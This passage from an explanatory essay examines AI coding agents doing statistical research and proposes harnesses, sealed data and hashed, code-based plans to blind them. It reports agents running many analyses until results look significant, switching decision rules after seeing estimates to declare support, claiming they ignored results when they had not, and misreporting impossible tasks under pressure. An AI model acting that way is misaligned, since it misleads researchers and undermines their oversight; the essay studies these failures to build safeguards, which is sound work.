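| Quoted spread between buying and selling prices | −6.6 to −6.2 |
| Realised spread, roughly the dealer's gross profit | +2.3 to +7.6 |
| Daily trading volume | −4.6 to +6.1 |
| Volatility within the day | +3.0 to +3.5 |
| Price impact of trades | −13.2 to −2.9 |

The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly but did not define volume. All 150 agents found that the spread had fallen. For volume, 90 agents counted dollars traded and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares traded and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are correct because the average share price rose over the decade, but a reader who saw only one report would have no reason to suspect the other result.

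Some of the spread came from the choice of model. Every Opus agent measured market efficiency with a variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals, while 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. So a researcher who picks a model also picks a method, probably without knowing it.

The agents were more uniform in other ways. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period changes that are common among human analysts. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated an experiment first run with 164 human teams and found that AI models concentrated on a narrow set of analyses. According to Gao and Xiao, those models wrote their code in one go from a description of the data, without seeing the data. They were in effect blind, but the two studies also used different models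 and datasets, so comparing them can't show whether blindness made the analyses more uniform.

Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written criticism from AI reviewers barely changed the spread of estimates. But when the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, 62 of the 87 that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Where agents settled on the same measure, the spread of estimates shrank by 80–99%. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence that they are right. Barnett's measurements similarly moved towards Einstein and de Haas's value after he heard about it.

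### Whether the result affects the choice

A wide spread of answers does not prove bias, because an agent could choose dollars over shares for reasons unrelated to how interesting the result was. To test whether seeing the outcome affects the agent's choice of analysis, researchers have to change the data and check whether the choice changes with the result.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, did this with newer models. They first simulated a trial, with 2,000 participants, of an employment programme that had no effect. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after six and twelve months. The agents had to use a standard regression, but could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the details of the model. Their task was to produce one compelling, defensible finding.

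An analysis fixed in advance would have given a significant result in 5% of these datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. Across the four agents tested, the rate ranged from 54% to 98%.

The false-positive formula for repeated analyses puts these rates in perspective. Eighteen independent tests with no real effect give at least one significant result with probability

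$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

Opus 5.5 therefore reported false findings about as often as someone who tested every outcome once and kept the best result. A rate of 88% would take about 41 independent tests. That many tests is possible because the agents could also test subgroups and change the model.

The request invited exploratory analysis, but the agents reported p-values that are valid only for confirmatory tests. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem, because the agent also decides which tests to count after seeing the data.

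Their second method measures directly how much an agent's choice depends on the result. Once an agent has chosen an analysis and reported a p-value $p$, they run its code on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into those where the result looks at least as strong as the original and those where it looks weaker. They then give the subsamples to fresh copies of the agent, with the same instructions, and count how often each copy chooses the same analysis. If $a_1$ is that frequency for the stronger subsamples and $a_0$ for the weaker ones, the corrected p-value is

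$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

Suppose the agent reports $p = 0.03$, and fresh copies of it choose the same analysis in 60% of the stronger subsamples and 20% of the weaker ones. The corrected value is $0.018/(0.018+0.194) = 0.085$, which is no longer significant. If the two frequencies were equal, the correction would leave $p$ unchanged.

On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so the results did not seem to influence it. GPT-6-Luna, working on survey data about immigration, chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search.

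Some agents selected strongly based on the results while claiming that they had not, so an agent's assurance that it ignored the results is weak evidence. Good behaviour on one dataset also does not guarantee the same on the next. Replaying an agent is a better check, but it takes many runs. In tests on data from three published studies, Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent 240 times for each result. The correction also assumes that the user wrote the instructions without looking at the data. Withholding the outcome takes one run and prevents this kind of selection instead of estimating it afterwards.

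### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also reach the wanted conclusion later, when it puts its estimates into words. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this with data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The hypothesis was that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5) each carried out the whole study 20 times under each of three sets of instructions.

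The first set of instructions was neutral, and the second told the agent that it believed the hypothesis. The third was a confirmatory instruction to try several defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Negative estimates would support the hypothesis.

| | Significantly negative estimates | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
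| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Telling the agents what they believed had little effect. Their average estimates hardly changed, and the number of supportive verdicts rose only to five for Claude Code and four for Codex, an increase that could be due to chance. The confirmatory instruction reversed Claude Code's usual verdict but changed its estimates much less.

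An agent can bias the conclusion through either of two decisions. The first is how to analyse the data, such as which countries to include or which other influences to adjust for. Changing this changes the estimates. The second is the decision rule, which defines what pattern of estimates counts as support. Changing the rule can reverse the conclusion even though the estimates stay the same.

For example, suppose that immigration has no effect on the answers to six survey questions, and that an agent estimates the effect on each question, with the six estimates being independent. Each estimate has a 50% chance of being negative and a 2.5% chance of being significantly negative.

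| Rule for declaring support | Chance of declaring support |
|---|---|
| At least four of the six are significantly negative | About 6 in a million |
| At least one of the six is significantly negative | 14% |
| At least four of the six are negative, significant or not | 34% |

Correlation between real survey answers brings the first two figures closer together, but an agent that picks the rule after seeing the estimates still has a wide choice. Claude Code did this openly in some runs. In one, it declared support because 16 of 18 effects were in the expected direction, a rule it introduced after seeing the effects. In another, it acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarised the results, then used a looser count instead of the test in its plan.

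Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that left out a decision rule. Claude Code stated a rule in 11 of its 20 neutral plans and eight of its 20 confirmatory ones. But based on their counts, missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation. Only 12 confirmatory runs lacked a rule, so at least six of the 18 that declared support must have had one. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule declared support. Some of the confirmatory rules may have been lenient from the start, and the agent may have ignored others. It quoted a rule from the plan in only two of the 20 confirmatory conclusions, compared with ten of the neutral ones.

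The finding that the estimates barely moved should also be interpreted cautiously. The percentages cover every model an agent fitted, and Claude Code fitted about 53 in an average neutral run. With 18.7% of results significantly negative, that is roughly ten per run, more than enough to support a one-sided summary without any new analysis. Claude Code also changed its methods under the confirmatory instruction, using ordinary linear regression in about 22% of cases, down from 60%. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest shift in the estimates.

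Human researchers' conclusions can also depart from their estimates. Among the original 73 teams, the share of statistically supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The teams received no confirmatory instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted one better than Claude Code did.

A companion paper, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), tested similar pressure on a simpler task. The agents had to reproduce published results, but some tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right response was to report this. Confirmatory instructions did not lower overall accuracy, but accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex.

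### Whether newer models behave the same way

The agents in Gao and Xiao's study and in Alizadeh's ran on models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. Gunsilius and colleagues tested later models and warn that specific findings about agents tend to be short-lived. They report that the latest models seem to resist steering by an assigned persona, which fits the weak effect of a stated belief in Alizadeh's experiment. Agents have not stopped selecting analyses by their results. The tests by Gunsilius and colleagues concern the choice of analysis, however, and do not show whether a newer Claude model would still reverse its verdict on request.

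Even agents of the same generation can differ. Under the confirmatory instruction, Claude Code and Codex changed their methods in unrelated ways, and only Claude Code changed its verdicts much. A model is not necessarily safe just because its predecessor or a competitor passed a test. A harness that withholds the outcome avoids relying on the model's good behaviour.

### What the lock has to cover

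Withholding the outcome would have stopped the agents in the simulated employment trial from picking whichever measure looked significant. It would have done much less to prevent Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts, because an agent writes its conclusion after it has seen the estimates. A locked plan therefore has to fix the decision rule as well as the outcome, the sample and the estimator. For example, the rule might be that the hypothesis is supported if the whole 95% confidence interval for one named scale lies below zero, and unsupported otherwise.

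The agent could ignore a stored rule, so the harness or a person should apply it and put the resulting verdict at the top of the report. The agent can still argue below the verdict that the rule was a poor one, and readers can judge that argument knowing the verdict under the plan.

The locked plan also has to cover all the runs of a study. Each of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents could have locked an honest plan before seeing any trades, and 60 of them could still have reported that volume fell. Someone who wanted that answer would have needed two or three runs on average, at a median cost of about $3 each, and could have discarded the runs that gave a different answer. The researcher should state in advance how many runs there will be, which models they will use and how the report will combine their results.

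Taking the median of all the runs prevents this kind of selection, but it can hide a real disagreement. For trading volume, the median was growth of 5.8% a year, even though four agents in ten had found a decline. A plan that requires the report to show every run would let readers see the two groups and ask what each had measured.

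## Plans written as prose and plans written as code

A harness can apply a decision rule only if the rule leaves nothing to interpret, and most written plans leave a lot. Suppose the plan for a trial of a tutoring programme reads, "We will exclude outliers and compare the groups." An analyst following this plan still has to make at least six choices.

| What the sentence leaves open | Common options | Number |
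|---|---|---|
| How to measure a score's distance from the rest | In standard deviations, in median deviations or by quartiles | 3 |
| How far away an outlier has to be | A looser or a stricter cut-off | 2 |
| Which scores to compare it with | Its own group or everyone | 2 |
| How often to apply the rule | Once, or until no outliers remain | 2 |
| How to compare the groups | Student's t-test, Welch's t-test or either of two rank tests | 4 |
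| Which direction to test | One-sided or two-sided | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 192 possible analyses. That count assumes everyone agrees on the outcome, the treatment of missing scores and the significance threshold, none of which the sentence mentions. Most of the analyses will give similar answers, but the differences can matter. An analyst who sees which group did better and then runs a one-sided test in that direction doubles the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%.

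### The same plan as code

Suppose the trial has 200 pupils in each group, and the researchers consider a gain of less than 3 points out of 100 too small to matter. Their plan could be a short program:

```
keep pupils who have a final test score
m = median of all scores, both groups together
d = median distance of the scores from m
drop, once, every score more than 4.5 * d away from m
if either group has fewer than 80 pupils left:
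    verdict = "no test"; stop
gain = mean(tutored) - mean(untutored)
low, high = 95% confidence interval for gain, Welch's method
verdict = matching row of the table
```

| Lower end of the interval | Upper end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 3 or more | Supported |
| 0 or below | 3 or more | Inconclusive |
| Any value | From 0 to just under 3 | Refuted: any gain is too small to matter |
| Any value | Below 0 | Refuted: tutored pupils did worse |

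Every possible interval matches exactly one row. An interval from 0.5 to 2.8 is statistically significant, and many papers would report it as a success, but under this plan it refutes the prediction. Stricter researchers might call the prediction supported only if the lower end is above 3. Researchers can use either rule, as long as they choose it before they see the interval.

### Forms that ask specific questions

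Researchers can also get some of this precision from a good form. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 free-text plans with 52 plans written on a 26-question form. All came from the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The team scored each plan on 29 choices, from 0 if the plan left the choice open to 3 if it fixed the choice and explicitly ruled out alternatives.

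The median score was 0.57 for free-text plans and 0.81 for plans written on the form. A randomly chosen form plan scored higher than a randomly chosen free-text plan about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The form helped most where it included a direct question.

| Choice | Free-text plans that left it open | Form plans that left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for drawing a conclusion | 85% | 2% |
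| Missing data | 81% | 29% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% |
| What to do if the data break the test's assumptions | 96% | 85% |
| Software and estimation method | 96% | 90% |

Even on the form, only 23% of plans described outliers precisely enough for someone else to find and treat them the same way. Two coders who read the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

The researchers chose their own format, so the form may not explain the whole difference. Those who used the form were also competing for $1,000 prizes, and reviewers checked that their plans were complete. But the pattern in the table is hard to explain by motivation alone, because a generally more careful group should also have done much better on software and assumptions.

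### A test that a computer can evaluate

In *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable*, Lakens and DeBruine (2020) propose storing a hypothesis test in a file that software can evaluate. Their example is a 2002 study by DeBruine in which 24 people played a money game with partners they saw only in photographs, some of them blended with the player's own face. Players were more likely to trust partners who resembled them, but not more likely to repay those partners' trust. DeBruine concluded that resemblance can increase prosocial behaviour. The paper had not specified whether an effect on one measure was enough to support this conclusion, so anyone repeating the study would have had to guess what counted as failure.

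The new file contains the data, the code for one t-test per measure, and criteria that compare the ends of each confidence interval with fixed numbers. The smallest difference of interest is 0.2, and the intervals are 97.5% instead of 95% to allow for two tests.

| | Interval for the difference | Lower end above 0? | Upper end above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.02 to 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
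| Repaying trust | −0.51 to 0.43 | No | Yes |

The data support the prediction if either measure has a yes in both columns, and falsify it if both measures have a no in the last column. Any other pattern is inconclusive. The program runs the tests, fills in the answers and returns "corroborate". If the rule had required an effect on both measures, the same data would have been inconclusive. Lakens and DeBruine wrote the rule 18 years after the results, so the example demonstrates the file format and is not a new test of the prediction.

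It also shows how easily prose and code can diverge. At one point Lakens and DeBruine write that support requires that at least one measure show an effect and that neither effect be statistically smaller than 0.2. The rule in the file checks the second condition only for the measure that showed the effect. If trusting had increased and the interval for repaying trust had an upper bound of 0.1, the result would have counted as support under the code but not under the sentence. Both versions give the same verdict on the 2002 data, so the verdict alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

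### Registering the paper before the data

Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier (2021), in *Reproducible Research in R*, extend the idea to the whole paper and call this preregistration as code. The researcher writes one function to simulate data in the expected format, a second to run the planned analysis and a third to turn the results into text and tables. Together the functions produce a draft paper with made-up results and a red warning that they are not real. The researcher archives this draft with a time stamp. When the real data arrive, one command reruns the analysis and replaces the results section.

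Code fixes details that few people would think to write down. For example, there are two common ways to program a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of raw scores: one assumes that both groups have equal variance, and the other does not. A plan that only names the test allows either version, but registered code contains only one.

The script alone may not be enough, because software changes over time and the script has to give valid results both before and after the data arrive. Peikert and colleagues cite a study of 62 registered reports in which 37 had scripts available, 31 of the scripts ran without error, and the results of only 21 articles could be reproduced. They therefore recommend archiving the software too, including the operating system.

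They followed their own advice in an example that tested whether men and women differ in Machiavellianism. They wrote the code without opening the dataset, then had to change how it read gender and the questionnaire answers. Anyone can compare the two versions line by line and see that the changes are harmless. An agent could avoid most such changes if it received the column names and answer codes before committing to its plan.

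### What an agent gains from a plan in code

An agent can run its plan on simulated data before it commits. In the tutoring trial, if scores have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the gain is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}} = 1.5$$

The 95% interval therefore extends about 2.95 points on either side of the estimate. Simulating thousands of trials would give roughly these verdicts:

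| True gain | Supported | Inconclusive | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 46% | 51% |
| 3 points | 51% | 46% | 2.5% |

Nearly half of these trials would be inconclusive. With 400 pupils in each group, that share would fall to about 17%. The researchers can learn this before seeing any real scores, while they can still recruit more pupils. Lakens and DeBruine's software can count verdicts in the same way.

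The harness can also run the program after the agent's session ends. This prevents the agent from replacing the planned test with a looser count, as Claude Code did in one run on the immigration data.

The program's output also makes the agent's report easier to check. A script can look up each estimate, interval and verdict in the report and flag any that differ from the output, whereas COMPare's researchers had to compare papers with plans by hand. Somebody still has to read the text, because the script would not catch an agent that reports the right numbers but argues that they don't matter.

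### What code leaves unsettled

A program can correctly calculate the gain in test scores even if the test covers material that only the tutored pupils practised. People who know about teaching have to judge whether the measure fits the question, because running the code won't show whether it does.

Locking a plan also locks in any bugs it has, and the tutoring program above has one. Suppose the test is too easy, and 130 tutored pupils and 90 untutored pupils get full marks. More than half of all the pupils then have the same score, so `d` is zero and the program drops everyone else as an outlier. All the remaining pupils have 100 points, so the gain is zero, and an interval from 0 to 0 refutes the prediction. The minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups still have more than 80 pupils.

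Simulated scores that follow a bell curve would never reveal this bug, so researchers should also test the program on data with many tied scores, empty groups or a miscoded variable. They can add checks that stop the program when its assumptions fail, but they can only write checks for failures they have thought of.

Code can also contain so many branches that it rules out almost nothing. A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions has up to 1,024 paths, many more than the vague sentence about outliers allows. Such branching can be legitimate, because the program still follows only one path for each dataset. Peikert and colleagues give the example of switching to a more robust method if the data violate a test's assumptions. But a program could also test one outcome after another until one is significant.

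A reviewer can distinguish these two programs by running each in full on many simulated datasets with no effect and counting how often it reports support. Counting branches would not distinguish them. The reviewer could refuse any confirmatory plan whose false positive rate is well above the rate it states. The simulated data have to be realistic, so the reviewer should also look at the code that generates them. A prose plan can't be tested this way, because nobody knows which path the analyst would take.

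Some of the plan still has to be in prose. This part should explain why the test score is a good measure of what the tutoring is meant to improve, and why 3 points is the smallest gain that matters. It should also describe any decisions that can't be reduced to code, such as judging a plot by eye. Finally, it should specify who may repair the program if it fails, and whether the prose or the code takes precedence if they conflict. The code should take precedence for the verdict, since the harness will run the code.

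### Frozen programs on sealed data

HEP-Ex-Bench, the physics benchmark with hidden true values, measures how well agents can write an analysis that runs without them. Novák and colleagues give an agent up to seven and a half hours to write a program, using one public simulated dataset and published methods from the web. They then freeze the program and run it offline on sealed datasets the agent has never seen. The true values and the simulated detector's response vary between datasets, so the program must recalibrate itself for each one.

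| Task | What the program has to find | Sealed datasets | Model with the best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | Mass and signal strength of the Higgs boson | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HiggsWidth | Width and signal strength of the Higgs boson | 30 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| LepCalib | Corrections for electrons and muons | 10 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| JetCalib | Corrections for jets, which are sprays of particles | 10 in the main text, 32 in the appendix | Gemini 4 Argon |

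The programs report measurements with error bars instead of verdicts, and the benchmark compares them with an expert analysis of the same data. If a program's error bar is $\sigma$, the expert's is $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, and the program's result is $z$ error bars from the truth, the penalty on that dataset is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}(z^2 - 1)$$

The main part of the score is $e^{-2\Delta}$, with $\Delta$ averaged over the datasets. It penalizes overconfidence slightly more than the same degree of imprecision. A program with accurate error bars twice as large as the expert's scores about 25%. One that measures as well as the expert but reports half the error scores about 20%, because its $z^2$ averages 4 instead of 1.

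Eleven models each attempted every task nine times. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Results varied widely between sessions. Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on HiggsLepMass, but its best attempt scored 89%. Giving the agents an expert's step-by-step plan did not seem to help. Their most common statistical mistake was reporting too small an error, which would have been hard to detect on a single dataset.

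For the two Higgs tasks, the benchmark also checks the report automatically by refitting the statistical model the program delivers, and it lowers the score if the reported values don't match the refit. Novák and colleagues tested the scoring with deliberately flawed programs. One that always reported a memorised value scored less than 1%, but one that ignored part of the data scored 76%, so a fairly high score does not guarantee a sound method.

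No session matched the expert on the first three tasks. On JetCalib, six sessions, all with Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the expert. Their corrections to the jet energy scale were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but their error bars were about half as wide. The expert's error bars were wide mainly because they allowed for flaws in the collision simulation that the sealed datasets did not include. On real data, the expert's caution might have been justified.

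## How a harness can withhold outcomes until a plan is committed

HEP-Ex-Bench could seal its datasets because it made its own data. Researchers who give an agent real data can get a similar separation from the harness, which needs one program to communicate with the agent and another to hold the outcomes.

### The lock in eight steps

Take the tutoring trial again. The agent may not see the final test scores until it has committed to a plan.

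1. Before the agent starts, a custodian (a separate process with its own account on the computer) moves the final scores to storage that the agent's account cannot read. The custodian has to find every copy, along with any column that would give the scores away, such as end-of-year grades.
2. The custodian gives the agent the column names, the answer codes, made-up final scores in the right format, and the permitted data, such as each pupil's age, group and earlier test results. Somebody who knows the data must decide what to permit, since a closely related earlier test could hint at the result.
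3. The agent writes a plan, made up of a program and a short explanation in prose. It tries the program on the made-up scores and then submits the plan. This exposes bugs only if the made-up scores include awkward cases.
4. The harness checks that the plan is complete. It confirms that the plan names the outcome, the sample and the method, and that the program returns exactly one verdict on each set of made-up scores. A person who hasn't seen the real scores should read the plan too.
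5. The harness stores the plan where the agent cannot change it, computes the plan's hash and sends the hash to an outside service that records the time. The researchers must not control that service.
6. A sealed runner, a process with no network connection and no contact with the agent, runs the stored program once on the real scores. It returns only the results that the plan lists, such as the gain, its confidence interval and the verdict. The list has to be short, or the run will reveal more about the scores than the test needs.
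7. The custodian releases the result and the plan together. It has to do this automatically, since anyone who read the result first could decide to withhold it.
8. The custodian lets the agent open the scores, and the harness marks everything the agent does from then on as exploratory. The marks help readers only if the researchers keep them in the paper.

Until the release, nothing that can read the scores can change the plan.

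| | Can read the final scores | Can change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | After the release | Until the harness stores it |
| Harness | Never | Never |
| Custodian | Always | Never |
| Sealed runner | During the one run | Never |

This table leaves out the researchers because they are the hardest to lock out. Whoever set up the custodian usually has its password. If that person has seen the scores and also writes the agent's instructions, they can reveal the answer in those instructions without sharing any files. The lock works best when somebody else runs the custodian, such as a university's data office, just as people outside the g-2 collaboration set its clock.

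Running the program only once is also hard, because it may crash if, for example, a school typed "absent" where the agent expected a number. The runner can then report the type of error and the line where the program stopped, without showing any scores. The agent repairs the program, and the harness stores both versions with their own hashes. A bug that gives a wrong answer without crashing will become apparent only after the release, so the plan also needs a rule for late corrections.

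### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing the smallest gain that matters from 3 points to 2 gives a completely different one. The chance that an unrelated file has the same string is about

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

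and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. Anyone with the published string can therefore compute the hash of the plan in the finished paper and check that the two match.

A hash also keeps a document secret, as long as nobody can guess the text. Someone sealing a verdict chosen from a short list should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

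For the lock to work, the plan has to exist before anybody who shaped it could see the outcome:

$$t_{\text{plan}} < t_{\text{outcome}}$$

A time-stamped hash gives the latest date at which the plan could have been written. $t_{\text{outcome}}$ has to come from a separate record of who opened the scores and when. The hash doesn't show that the plan is good, that the runner followed it, or that it was the only plan, since a researcher could commit to five plans and reveal only one.

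The date of the plan also needs independent confirmation, because the owner of a computer can set its clock and so change the dates on local files. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether an agent does better at science questions when it gets long instructions written for a particular profession, such as bioinformatics. Before the main runs on 4 September 2026, he fixed the questions and the planned comparisons in a local analysis plan. Outsiders have to trust him about the plan's date, and because he kept the logs private, the order of events is hard for them to check.

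There are still good reasons to trust this result. Kassis reported that the instructions did not help, even though he works for the organisation that made them. On 60 bioinformatics problems, agents with the instructions solved 46.7% on average and agents without them solved 56.7%. He also listed his departures from the plan. When he fixed bugs in the grading program, he reported the difference both before the fix (9.4 percentage points) and after it (10.0). An outside time stamp on the plan's hash would have taken almost no effort and would have let readers check the date themselves.

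### Three stages and a human gate

Moreno and colleagues repeated known collider measurements with agents running in a framework called Just Furnish Context. One agent coordinates the work and hands each phase to fresh copies of the model. A phase ends when its agents have written a document and reviewer agents have approved it.

The framework unblinds an analysis in three stages. The agents first fit Asimov data. They then run the whole analysis on a random 10% of the real data in the signal region, which already gives away part of the answer. At this point the framework stops and shows a person the draft report, the 10% results and a checklist with seven conditions:

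1. The background model has passed its tests in every validation region.
2. The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
3. The expected results make physical sense.
4. The fit recovers artificial signals that the agents add to the data.
5. The 10% sample shows nothing unexpectedly wrong.
6. Every review by other agents has ended in a pass.
7. The draft is ready to publish apart from the full results.

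The person can approve, ask for changes or stop the analysis. The agents can analyse the full dataset only after approval. The list is close to what reviewers in a large collaboration should ask for, but it has no rule for what the agents may change after unblinding.

### Forbidden by instruction

Moreno and colleagues instructed their agents to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved", but they describe no technical barrier, and the agents could apparently have opened the hidden data at any time. The researchers' prompt gave the location of the data, and the agent that fitted the 10% sample seems to have drawn that sample itself, which would require access to the whole file. The CMS data are also public.

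Moreno and colleagues describe their toolkit as largely a set of structured prompts. They warn that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. For example, some agents kept setting font sizes in plots in a way the instructions forbade. That mistake is harmless, but the order not to look at the signal region is also an instruction in a long context, so an agent might ignore it too. There is no evidence that any agent did. Physicists at CMS follow much the same rule, and the toolkit was designed to copy how they work.

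To enforce the instruction, researchers would give the signal region to a custodian, which would draw the 10% sample. Permissions are often wider than people intend, so the agent should have an account that can open only the files on a written list. Before the real run, the harness can try to open a dummy outcome file from the agent's account and cancel the run if the file opens.

### Close agreement with wide error bars

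The agents' results mostly agreed with the reference values, but most of their error bars were much wider than the published ones.

| | Agents' result | Reference value | Agents' error divided by reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.189 ± 0.003 | 13 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.495 ± 0.004 | 3 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 21 |
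| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.001 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 3 |

Across all nine results, the median ratio of the error to the published error is 12, and errors that large make it easy to agree with a reference value. Only the Z width and the Higgs signal strength have errors less than four times the published ones, and the Z width is the result that disagreed. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading too much into the agreement for the Higgs and the strong force. Some of the extra error comes from the archived data, which are often incomplete.

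### The Higgs result that moved after unblinding

After unblinding, the agent corrected a weakness in its Higgs analysis that had passed both the review and the human gate. The correction raised the signal strength from 0.34 ± 1.20 to 1.20 ± 1.13, where 1 is the expected value.

The problem was the background from pairs of top quarks, which can imitate the Higgs decay. The agents had taken its size from simulation and allowed it to vary by 35%, a figure that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. Once the agent added its unused control-region measurement, the fit put the background at 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated amount.

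The simulation was too high in all three control regions, so the correction was probably justified, but the size of the shift deserves a question. If a second estimate uses all the information in the first plus some more, the difference between the two should typically be about

$$\sqrt{1.20^2 - 1.13^2} \approx 0.40$$

The actual shift was 0.86, about twice that, and a shift that large would happen by chance roughly one time in 30. The formula is valid only if the original 35% was a fair statement of the uncertainty, which an arbitrary figure may well not be. A reviewer should still ask whether anything else changed between the two fits.

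The timing is a bigger concern, because the framework has the agent compare the full result with the expected one right after unblinding, which encourages stopping bias. The choice doesn't affect the physics conclusion here, because both values are consistent with 1 and with no signal. In a more precise measurement, the same sequence of events could turn a surprising result into an expected one.

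Under the lock, 0.34 would have been the confirmatory result, with 1.20 reported beside it as a labelled correction. Moreno and colleagues report both values in their paper. The agents also condensed the analysis into a short letter, whose abstract gives only 1.20.

A stricter completeness check could have caught the problem while the agents were still blind. The harness could require a source for every uncertainty in the fit, and the 35% uncertainty, which had none, would have failed. It could also run each test on a deliberately wrong model to see whether the test can reject it. The agents' first goodness-of-fit program was faulty and gave almost every fit a near-perfect p-value of about 0.99. The standard test gave 0.065, a narrow pass.

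### A holdout that did not exist during the search

If an outcome file doesn't exist yet, researchers don't have to guard it. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (March 2026) let an agent search for a better way to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit only one script. A fixed program, the evaluator, ran each new version of the script on data up to 2016, gave it only information from before each forecast date, and returned the average size of its errors. The agent kept a version if the score improved, discarded it otherwise, and logged every attempt.

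After three separate searches with 661 attempts in total, Shin added data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each winning script once on the new data. The table gives the errors relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| | Attempts | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
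| Run 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

The average improvement fell from 27% on the search data to 5% on the later data, and Run 3 became worse than the simple average. A reader who saw only the search scores would have preferred Run 3 to Run 1. The later data cover 36 quarters, too few to rule out luck even for Run 2's improvement (p = 0.13).

Shin's loop does not need a locked plan for the search, because the search is openly exploratory. The final script serves as the plan, and the later data as the hidden outcome. The loop is safer than Just Furnish Context here, because even an agent that disobeyed its instructions could not have found the later data in its working folder.

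The loop also lets us compare rules written in prose with rules enforced by code. The instructions prohibited combining the chosen method with others, but they also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. In Run 2, the agent switched to a different way of ranking and combining forecasters, and in Run 3 it ended with a blend of methods. The agent was also barred from editing the evaluator, and software could enforce that rule by detecting any edit and treating the attempt as a failure.

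The remaining weakness is that the outcomes were available elsewhere. The model may have learned from its training text how the euro area economy performed after 2016, including the collapse of 2020. It could have used this knowledge only indirectly, because it was writing a rule for combining forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. Shin still treats the holdout as a guardrail rather than as proof. As with any published result, the safeguard is to use outcomes newer than the model and to block web access.

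### Sealing the expert's answer

Hashes can also protect a comparison between an agent and a person. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that measures electronic devices at very low temperatures. It had to work out how the atom-thick carbon sheets in two graphene devices were stacked. The agent took its own measurements, so the team had no outcome file to lock and instead had to hide the verdict of an expert who had already measured the same devices.

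The team wrote the protocol in July 2026 and froze the agent's instructions and reference library in August. Before each session, the expert sent two hashes to the operator who supervised the agent. One was of his verdict, including his confidence, and the other was of a Raman record, a reference measurement made with laser light. The operator stored both hashes in the project's repository. The team also searched the agent's materials for words such as "benchmark" that might reveal that its answer would be compared with a known one.

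The team then opened the documents in a fixed order. The operator first stored the agent's conclusion. The team next checked the Raman record against its hash and gave it to a fresh copy of the agent, so that the copy could combine the two kinds of evidence. The team opened the expert's verdict last. It could not influence the agent, and the expert could not change it after reading the agent's conclusion.

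It also mattered that the operator was blind to the expert's verdict. After the agent reached its conclusion on the three-layer device, the operator asked it for a more detailed measurement. An operator who knew the verdict might have asked only if the agent was wrong. The extra measurement did not change the conclusion.

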